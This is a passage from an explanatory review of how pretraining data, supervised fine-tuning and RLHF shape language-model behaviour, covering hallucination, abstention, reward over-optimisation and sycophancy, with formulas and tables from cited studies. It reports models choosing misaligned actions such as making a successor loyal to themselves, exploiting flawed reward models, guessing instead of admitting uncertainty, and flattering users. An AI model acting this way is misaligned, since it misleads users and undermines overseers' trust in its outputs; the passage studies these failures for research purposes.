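| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
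| Safest text and rewritten harmful passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles on ethics | 20.0% |

With the warning tag and steering as well, the rate fell to about 8%. In the second row, removing bad conduct from the text made the model slightly worse. This is a problem for the argument from the training text, because removal should have helped if bad conduct in the text were the whole problem. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. A follow-up by much of the same team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), again found that a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models came from adding the rewritten text and refusals 20% or 60% of the way through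 pretraining.

Other researchers have changed what the pretraining text says about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The normally pretrained model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the pretraining text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. On scenarios for which the team had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI helped less, lowering the rates to 31% and 22% respectively.

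With two options, a model choosing at random would score 50%, so the normal model's 45% may reflect indifference more than any inclination to misbehave. The fall to 9% is harder to explain away, and it survived post-training. After identical SFT and direct preference optimization, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model that had read the positive documents chose badly in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the normal one. The price was a loss of two to four percentage points on standard capability tests. A single multiple-choice question is still a long way from an agent with real power, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge. (Other developers write such documents about the constitution they want a model to follow.)

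Developers who filter pretraining text still use the later stages of training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text. They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to train a separate safety model from the pretrained model, and distilled the safety model and a more capable model into the final one.

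### Base models that have read assistants

None of the experiments on pretraining text shows that a model can learn good conduct without preference training, either its own or that of the models that helped produce its data. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to label harmful text and an instruction-tuned Llama model to write articles on ethics. Tice and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and other assistant models to write their documents. These assistants had been through post-training that included preference training, which shaped the text used to train the new models.

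The same thing happens unintentionally through the chatbot replies now scattered across the web. A recent base model may have learned how an assistant talks by predicting these replies. There is no good public measure of how much of this text a typical corpus contains. The nearest figure comes from Tice and colleagues, whose filter flagged 9.3% of their pretraining documents, but it targeted discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds, not chatbot transcripts.

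Developers also add such text deliberately. The normally pretrained model in Maini and colleagues' experiments was trained partly on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style articles written by Mistral's assistant Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to the last stage of pretraining to familiarize their models with the test format. So the term "base model" no longer reliably means a model trained only on what people happened to write.

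When a base model from 2025 or 2026 answers politely, it may have learned to do so from chatbot outputs in its pretraining data. Older models are better controls. Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the URIAL result on Llama 2 70B is more informative than a similar result on a new model. But aligned models still influenced that result through the prompt, because Lin and colleagues modelled their sample answers on ChatGPT's style and adapted the instructions from Llama 2's chat version. LIMA is cleaner evidence because humans wrote most of its examples.

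### Which kind of good behaviour a base model can manage

A language model does not need RLHF to behave well in an ordinary single exchange. A strong base model can give a useful answer when a short prompt describes the situation, and sometimes when the software just picks the most probable token at each step. It does worse as a conversation goes on, and its good behaviour depends on settings and prompts that a user of an open model can change.

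Without a prompt, the base model Llama 2 13B complied with most harmful requests. Putting three examples in the prompt cut compliance to 5%, so pretraining had already given the model the ability to refuse. But the test used plain requests, and an attacker would reword them or try to persuade the model to drop the role it was playing. On a truthfulness test, the prompt closed a little over half the gap between the base model and the chat version. The questions in that test invite popular misconceptions, which a model that predicts human writing well is likely to repeat.

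Stable values are the hardest case to judge. The model's choices in Tice and colleagues' scenarios show that pretraining can give it a tendency that outlasts some further training, but not why it chooses as it does or whether it would choose the same way when the stakes were real.

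## Why copying answers can teach a model to make things up

The most specific argument against copying is that a model can learn to make things up from demonstrations that contain no errors. Leo Gao made this argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), and Schulman's talk and Goldberg's post made the same argument two years later. The result is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a plausible but false statement by a language model.

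Goldberg had already considered two better-known arguments for reinforcement learning (RL). One is that SFT penalises a model for wording a correct answer differently from the demonstration. He never found this convincing, since SFT works well in practice. The other is that demonstrations give only positive feedback. A careless teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, but a learner that proposes its own answers is told when they are wrong. He accepted this as part of the case for RL, but thought only the argument from knowledge showed that RL was necessary.

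### The argument in five steps

For questions that test a model's memory, the argument runs as follows:

1. Users want the model to answer if it learned the answer in pretraining, and to say "I don't know" if it didn't.
2. The people who write or collect demonstrations don't know which facts the model has learned.
3. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answer either way.
4. When the model lacks the fact, SFT therefore trains it to assert something without any basis. If the habit carries over to other questions, the model will make things up.
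5. Scoring the model's own answers has no such effect, because invented answers are usually wrong and score badly.

In Schulman's example, as The Decoder reports it, a training set includes a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The target answer, "Solo", is correct, but if the title never appeared in the pretraining text, the model can't retrieve it and instead learns to produce something that looks like a film title. Because the loss is largest for improbable targets, training pushes the model to change most when it lacks the fact.

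Gao put the same point in terms of probability. Suppose the demonstrator relies on some information $h$ that the model doesn't have. The model that best imitates the demonstrator's output $x$ then averages over everything $h$ might be:

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random, in proportion to the probability the model assigns it, and then writing as if that value were known. For example, people who know a birthday state it confidently, so a model that imitates them without knowing the date will guess one and state it just as confidently. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator will learn to ask for information it doesn't need, which Gao considered less dangerous.

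Goldberg noted that the argument could fail at step 4. The model might memorise the question and its answer without learning any general habit, which would be harmless but also useless. So the argument depends on how SFT generalises, which experiments have to settle.

### Copying a teacher that knows different things

In distillation, the demonstrations reflect the teacher's knowledge. Suppose a teacher model receives 100 questions, answers 80 correctly and declines the other 20 because it can't answer them. The student can correctly answer 45 of the 80 and 5 of the 20.

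| | Student knows the answer | Student doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher answers | 45 supported answers | 35 unsupported assertions | 80 |
| Teacher declines | 5 needless refusals | 15 fitting refusals | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

All 100 of the teacher's replies were honest, but this student should not learn 40 of them. A more knowledgeable teacher would do more harm. If it answered 95 of the questions and the student knew 48 of those answers, copying would train the student to assert 47 answers it doesn't know.

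Schulman predicted that Alpaca, a small model whose developers had trained it on the outputs of an OpenAI model, would hallucinate more for this reason. (Imitation models did turn out to be weak on facts.)

### What happens when a model trains on facts it lacks

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports the first careful test of step 4. The researchers checked which factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", Google's base model PaLM 2-S could answer. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts at the question. Then they fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

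The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had hardly learned any of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm was large. The accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the test questions, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on facts the base model had known reliably. The damage also spread across topics, so training on where places are could hurt answers about who founded an organisation. With the dataset's natural mix, in which 36% of facts were unknown, overall accuracy fell only from 43.5% to 41.8%.

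Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew more tightly by inventing the facts. They made up people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, and continued pretraining a small Qwen model on some of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about all four attributes, using people it hadn't seen for one attribute and people it had seen for the rest. Three passes of fine-tuning, a normal amount in practice, cut accuracy on the attribute taught with new people by more than half, even though the test covered only people the model had already learned about. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real-world questions.

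The damage was worst when every training example for an attribute was new to the model. Even a few such examples did severe damage, though mixing in familiar ones delayed it. That may explain why Gekhman and colleagues, who mostly trained on mixtures, saw little harm early on. It also suggests that distillation is riskiest on a specialised subject that the teacher knows and the student doesn't know at all. Dang and colleagues traced the harm to the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. Adding a little familiar material near the end of training restored much of the attention to the name and much of the accuracy.

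Both experiments measured whether a model could still recall facts it had once known. That is real harm, but it isn't quite the harm in step 4, which is that the model asserts things it never knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing that. They proposed that a model learns a single "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions, namely whichever distribution of replies gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

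$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target or reward attached to example $i$. In SFT, the best blind guess reproduces the mix of targets that unfamiliar questions had in training. To check this, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly across the letters for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the model came to choosing B half the time and C half the time. If the student in the 100-question example behaved this way, it would make something up on 70% of the questions it couldn't answer, because 35 of its 50 unfamiliar targets were assertions.

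SFT isn't the only source of hallucination, however. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their bound is

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

The left side is the chance that the model produces a false statement. On the right, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the error rate from using the model's probabilities to sort true statements from false ones in an even mixture. The numbers of valid and false statements are $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the sorting is little better than chance for people whose birthday was not in the text. Each right date has 364 wrong ones, so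 $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is tiny and the bound is high. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem also covers prompts paired with valid replies, which Kalai and colleagues compare to distillation. So a student model can make up facts after copying a teacher that makes no errors, though it may also have made them up before. On this account, pretraining produces the tendency to make up facts, and copying the answers maintains it.

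### Matching the answers to the student

Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Trainers don't start out knowing which questions a model can answer, but they can find out by asking it each one many times. The test that Gekhman and colleagues used seems to work. Even after fine-tuning, their models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions classed as unknown. But the test takes a lot of computation, since sorting the whole dataset required more than 15 million answers.

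With that information, SFT can teach a model to abstain. R-Tuning, a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues, compares a model's own answers with the correct ones and trains it to express uncertainty where they differ. Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". Converted to outcomes per 100 test questions, these were the results:

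| Target for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Best stopping point | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| The correct answer | 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With the new targets, the model made about three-fifths fewer errors but also gave seven fewer correct answers, and long training no longer did much harm. Deleting the unknown facts would also have prevented the harm from long training, but the model would have had no examples of declining to learn from.

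Schulman accepted that SFT can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but he thought it could not teach the model when to do so, and he wanted RL to set these "behavioral boundaries". An experiment by Kang and colleagues is evidence against this view. They trained one model to say "I don't know" to the questions it found unfamiliar. They trained another on just as many "I don't know" replies, but without matching them to what the model knew. Only the model with matched replies declined more often as questions became less familiar. Both models were trained with ordinary SFT, so the difference came from which questions were paired with "I don't know".

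In the 100-question example, the trainer can sample the student's answers and compare them with the teacher's. This exposes the 35 unsupported assertions, which the trainer can replace with refusals. The 5 needless refusals are harder to find because the teacher gave no answers to those questions. A refusal is more likely to be needless if the student gives the same answer each time it is sampled. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used a similar check, without any training, on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if it judged that its answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The method also can't catch a false answer that a model gives every time.

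There is also no sharp line between knowing and not knowing. Gekhman and colleagues counted some facts as known even though the model recalled them only in occasional samples. Training on facts that the model recalled some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for training on facts that it always recalled. A trainer who replaced every unreliable answer with a refusal would lose that benefit. Even so, according to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the basic idea to Llama 3 by choosing fine-tuning examples that fit what the model had learned in pretraining.

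### When a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Step 5 has a gap too, because whether RL discourages guessing depends on the rewards. Let $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is right. Answering earns more on average than abstaining when

$$p\,r_c+(1-p)\,r_w>r_a\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{r_a-r_w}{r_c-r_w}$$

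Kang and colleagues used the same training algorithm with two such schemes, each giving $+2$ for a correct answer and $-3$ for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored $-3$, the threshold was zero, and the model guessed more often as the questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, the threshold was 0.6, and the model increasingly abstained instead.

Many graders use a scheme with a threshold of zero, in which a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. Kalai and colleagues state the consequence in their 2025 paper as a formal observation. Let $\mathcal R_c$ be the possible replies to a question $c$, $\mathcal A_c$ the abstentions among them, and $\rho_c$ the model's beliefs about which grader $g_c$, and so which answer key, is the true one. Then

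$$\mathcal A_c\;\cap\;\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_c}\;\mathbb E_{g_c\sim\rho_c}\big[g_c(r)\big]=\emptyset$$

Under this kind of grading, however unsure a model is, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, because it might be correct and an abstention always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined used this grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

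On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Subtracting as little as a twentieth of a point for each error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

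Benchmarks usually measure models instead of training them, so this isn't direct evidence about RL. But developers choose data and methods by these scores, and some training rewards work the same way. If a program gives 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for anything else, a model that doesn't know the answer does best by guessing. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala says that post-training that treats "I don't know" as an error destroys calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. GPT-4 fits that account, since it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RL and much less so afterwards.

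Another problem is that human graders can reward only what they believe. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference from them. Schulman conceded in his talk that RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". If a false answer convinces the grader with probability $b$, then $p$ in the formula becomes $p+(1-p)b$. If a model's guesses are right 10% of the time and its false answers convince the grader 60% of the time, its guesses will pass 64% of the time. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so RL will teach the model to guess.

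Comparisons also don't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but rewards that follow this order can put the confidence threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. A reward model does learn gaps between the three, but the gaps reflect how often raters preferred one reply to another, which may have little to do with how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above $t$. The penalty is 3 points for $t=0.75$ and 9 for $t=0.9$. They proposed this for tests, though a trainer could presumably use the same scheme as a reward.

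Goldberg anticipated some of these difficulties. Since RL can't reinforce an "I don't know" that never appears in the samples, he suggested teaching the phrase through SFT first. He also worried that models might then overuse it, and thought suitable rewards would be "not easy to get right". Gao pointed out that the KL penalty discourages correcting overconfidence as much as any other change of the same size.

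### Whether RL is required

The argument implies that to teach a model when to say "I don't know", the trainer needs information about what that particular model knows, and has to use it in targets or rewards that favour abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer. It doesn't imply that the trainer must use RL. SFT taught a model to abstain selectively when the targets matched what the model knew, and RL taught a model to guess when the rewards favoured guessing.

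Goldberg could reply that this is RL in his broad sense, since a trainer who samples a model's answers and checks them against a key is scoring them. His claim holds under that definition, but it is no longer a reason to use a reward model, PPO or human comparisons, because a developer could score the answers once, write the new targets and run ordinary SFT.

RL is more convenient for long answers. A biography mixes facts that the model knows with facts that it doesn't, so a matched demonstration can include only the facts it knows, and writing one for each prompt is expensive. With RL, the reward can be based on the number of true and false statements in whatever the model writes. Kang and colleagues tried this on biographies and plot summaries, with $+2$ for each true statement and $-3$ for each false one. They trained one reward model on text by GPT-3.5 and another on text by Llama 2 7B,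 the base model they were training to write.

| Training | True statements in biographies | True statements in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on standard texts | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama 2's own text | 64% | 80% |

Switching from SFT to RL helped somewhat, but matching the reward model to the learner helped more. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text overrated unfamiliar claims because its training data gave high scores to claims it couldn't check. The SFT texts in this comparison weren't matched to the model's knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how well SFT on matched texts would have done on long answers.

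Preference training in the teacher isn't enough to make a distilled student honest. At best, it matches the teacher's refusals to the facts the teacher has learned. A student that copies those refusals unchanged can end up answering questions it has no basis for answering and refusing ones it could answer correctly. Both errors should be rare if the two models come from the same base model, because they will have learned mostly the same facts. The risk is greatest when a small model copies a much larger one from another developer.

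## What human comparisons teach that demonstrations do not

A trainer can check a reply about someone's birthday against an answer key, but not a summary or a letter of complaint. For such tasks, the case for RLHF rests on what people can teach a model by comparing replies. Supporters claim three advantages. First, people can recognise a better reply than they could write, so a model may surpass its teachers. Second, each comparison identifies a worse reply as well as a better one. Third, RLHF scores the whole reply, while SFT penalises every departure from the demonstration's wording.

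### How the two signals differ

Suppose a demonstration calls a blue whale "huge", and at that position the model currently gives a probability of 0.3 to "enormous" and 0.3 to "tiny". The model computes these probabilities from a raw score $z_j$ for each token $j$, and the slope of the SFT loss with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbf 1[j=y^\star]$$

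The last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Training therefore pushes down "enormous" and "tiny" equally hard, although "enormous" is a synonym of the demonstrated word and "tiny" would make the sentence false. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one reason for their 2020 experiment.

For a comparison, the reward model's loss has these slopes:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial r(x,y_l)}=-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial r(x,y_w)}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)$$

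Training pushes the losing reply's reward down and the winning reply's reward up with equal force. That force is 0.88 when the reward model scores the loser 2 points above the winner and 0.12 when it scores the loser 2 points below, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence.

The complaint about wording is weaker than it looks, because SFT uses many demonstrations. If half the demonstrators write "huge" and half "enormous", the model with the lowest loss gives each word a probability of 0.5, and almost no probability to "tiny", because nobody wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues also point out that the loss rewards copying bad demonstrations, and adding more demonstrations doesn't fix this. If one demonstrator in ten invents a detail, a model that imitates them perfectly will do so in one reply out of ten.

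The argument about judging and writing is a claim about people. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), annotators can judge replies that are better than those they create, which lets training explore replies that nobody could have demonstrated. Liu and colleagues make the more modest point that comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. (Theorists have since tried to make the gap between generating and verifying precise.)

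### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues tested these ideas on 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its poster. They first trained GPT-3-style models to copy the posters' summaries, holding back about 5% of the posts, and then applied RLHF. Labellers compared summaries with detailed instructions and regular feedback from the researchers, and came to agree with them 77% of the time. The main measure was how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the poster's own.

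A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. In one published example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The supervised model's summary includes the date with a girl he met a few days ago and his question about what to bring. The feedback model's summary also includes that this is his first ever date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. Labellers' ratings showed the same pattern, with the largest improvement in how much of the post's important information a summary covered.

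The feedback models wrote better summaries than the posters who supplied their demonstrations. Labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 7 out of 7 in 45% of cases, compared with 23% for the posters' summaries and 20% for those of the supervised model of the same size. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time, but length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model.

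However, summaries dashed off for Reddit are easy to surpass, and copying can sometimes surpass similarly weak references too. On a dataset of news articles, where labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary, an ordinary supervised model also beat the references when its outputs were sampled close to the most probable one. Sampling this way tends to filter out individual writers' lapses. Meta's team similarly reported in *Llama 2* that replies sampled from the SFT model often rivalled those that annotators had written by hand. These results weaken the idea that a model trained on demonstrations must be worse than the people who wrote them. They also give a good practical reason to stop buying demonstrations, because annotators who write no better than the model can teach it little by example but can still say which of its replies is best.

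The experiment also tested the claim about scoring whole replies fairly directly. SFT trains a model to give good summaries a high probability, so Stiennon and colleagues could check whether that probability measures quality. On pairs of summaries written by the feedback models, the supervised model's probabilities matched labellers' preferences no more than half the time, which is no better than chance. The reward model matched them 62% of the time. A larger supervised model didn't reliably help. ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on supervised models' summaries, but only about 50% of the time on the feedback models'. Closeness to a demonstration can separate poor text from decent text, but it seems to be much worse at separating decent text from good.

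### InstructGPT, arm by arm

In the InstructGPT experiment, Ouyang and colleagues compared four kinds of model, each at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 prompted with worked examples, GPT-3 after SFT on labellers' demonstrations, and GPT-3 after both SFT and RLHF. About 40 contractors supplied the human data and judged the models' responses to prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training set.

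The labellers' preferences followed that order, with plain GPT-3 last. At the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons and to prompted GPT-3 in 71%. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is the best-known result, but it is weak evidence about the effect of training on comparisons, because the small model had also been through SFT and GPT-3 had neither kind of training. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model is the relevant baseline for whether copying is enough, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to it about 73% of the time.

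Results on other measures were more mixed. The first five rows below are for the largest models, and the last is from OpenAI's announcement. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The toxicity scores come from an automatic classifier, and lower is better.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
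| True answers on TruthfulQA | 28% | 52% | 71% |
| True and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity when told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity when told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Made-up details when working from a supplied text | 41% | 8% | 17% |

RLHF helped most on TruthfulQA. Almost half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative, while nearly all of InstructGPT's were informative. But the size of the gain depended on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, 32% of InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative, compared with 21% of the SFT model's.

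RLHF gave almost no improvement in toxicity over SFT, and it made the model more likely to produce offensive text when asked. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, so the comparisons favoured responses that complied with such requests.

The last row appears to count against the claim about negative feedback. If comparisons teach a model what is wrong, the model trained on them should invent less than the one trained only on demonstrations, but it invented about twice as much. Length may be part of the reason. Half of the demonstrations for labeller-written prompts were at most 18 tokens long, and a very short reply has little room for invention. In a separate human rating of toxicity, the SFT model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its very short or broken-off replies might be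 the reason. Even so, when labellers prefer a fuller reply with one invented detail to a bare one, they teach the model to risk inventing details.

### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

Neither experiment gave the two methods equal human data. Customers wrote 11% of the prompts in InstructGPT's SFT data, 80% of the prompts used to train its reward model, and all of the prompts used in the reinforcement stage. Each of the two later sets was also more than twice as large as the SFT set. Because the test prompts also came from customers, the RLHF model had been trained on far more prompts like those in the test, which may explain part of its 73% win rate. Its RLHF training also used about twelve times as much computation as SFT, though both amounts were tiny compared with pretraining.

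The choice of demonstrations mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 model won only 27%, though the SFT model was trained on about one-eightieth as many prompts. By this measure, better-chosen demonstrations made about as much difference as adding RLHF did.

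The experiment's design partly favoured the weaker models. The researchers used the reward model to choose the best version of the SFT model and the best prompt for GPT-3, so even the models without RLHF benefited indirectly, to some extent, from human comparisons. The SFT model's loss on held-out demonstrations started to worsen after one pass through the data, but its reward and human ratings kept improving for longer, and they trained it for 16 passes. A team with only demonstrations might well have stopped training after the first pass.

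In the Reddit experiment, the supervised model was trained on more examples than the reward model, but the posters who wrote them had never seen the researchers' criteria for a good summary, whereas the labellers had studied those criteria and used them to judge the results. Some of the gap between the supervised model and the model trained with human feedback therefore reflects information about the criteria, which the labellers could also have put into demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they had no baseline trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, because they had spent their budget on thousands of hours of comparisons.

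A fair test would give two groups of equally trained labellers the same prompts and the same number of hours, and have one group write replies while the other ranks them. Without such a test, the two experiments show that comparisons added a lot to the demonstrations these teams had, but they don't rule out that better demonstrations could have done the same.

### Too much of a good score

A policy that optimises too hard against a reward model exploits its errors. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with real labellers when they trained a series of policies against an early reward model, letting each move further from the supervised model than the last. Labellers' approval of the summaries rose over the first few policies, then fell while the predicted reward kept rising, until summaries with higher scores were worse.

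*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which more of the measured reward means less of the true one. To trace the whole curve, researchers need far more judgements than people can supply, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge, and its verdicts counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. (Gao and Schulman are the same two researchers who argued that copying teaches models to make things up.)

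Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The true reward followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The first formula is for reinforcement learning. The second is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods; this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. At $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, the curve returns to zero and the policy has lost everything it gained. The second formula was fitted to samples of up to 1,000 replies and then correctly predicted the results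 for up to 60,000.

Random error in the reward model would not by itself produce such a curve. If a proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then half of every gain in the proxy is real, so the true reward never falls. The fall suggests that reward models make systematic mistakes. One known example is a bias toward longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

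Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward model was hardly better than chance. In this set-up, the KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings. The "true" judge was itself a reward model and its verdicts were perfectly consistent, so results with real human preferences could differ somewhat.

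Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

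A model that perfectly maximises a flawed score can end up worse than it started. Copying is safer in this respect, because a model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly ends up about as good as they are.

### When raters like to be agreed with

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Over-optimisation depends on errors in the reward model, but sycophancy can arise even when the reward model predicts its raters correctly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters in a public set of Anthropic's preference data were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs. It also cites a 2025 study in which models complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had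 become excessively flattering, and later reports blamed post-training that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes the problem worse. Let $p$ be the chance that the starting model agrees with a user's false claim. When optimisation is weak, their result for the change in that chance is, with $\beta$ again the strength of the KL penalty,

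$$\Delta p\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

The last bracket is the difference between the average reward for agreeing and for correcting the user. If it is positive, sycophancy grows.

A small bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose the model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters choose the agreeable reply over the correction 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. Under the exact formula for the best policy, agreement rises to 41% with $\beta=1$ and to 84% with $\beta=0.2$, which allows stronger optimisation. At 84%, the model agrees far more often than the raters' choices would suggest, because training makes the kind of reply they prefer more frequent. If raters had favoured the correction by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to 3% with $\beta=0.2$.

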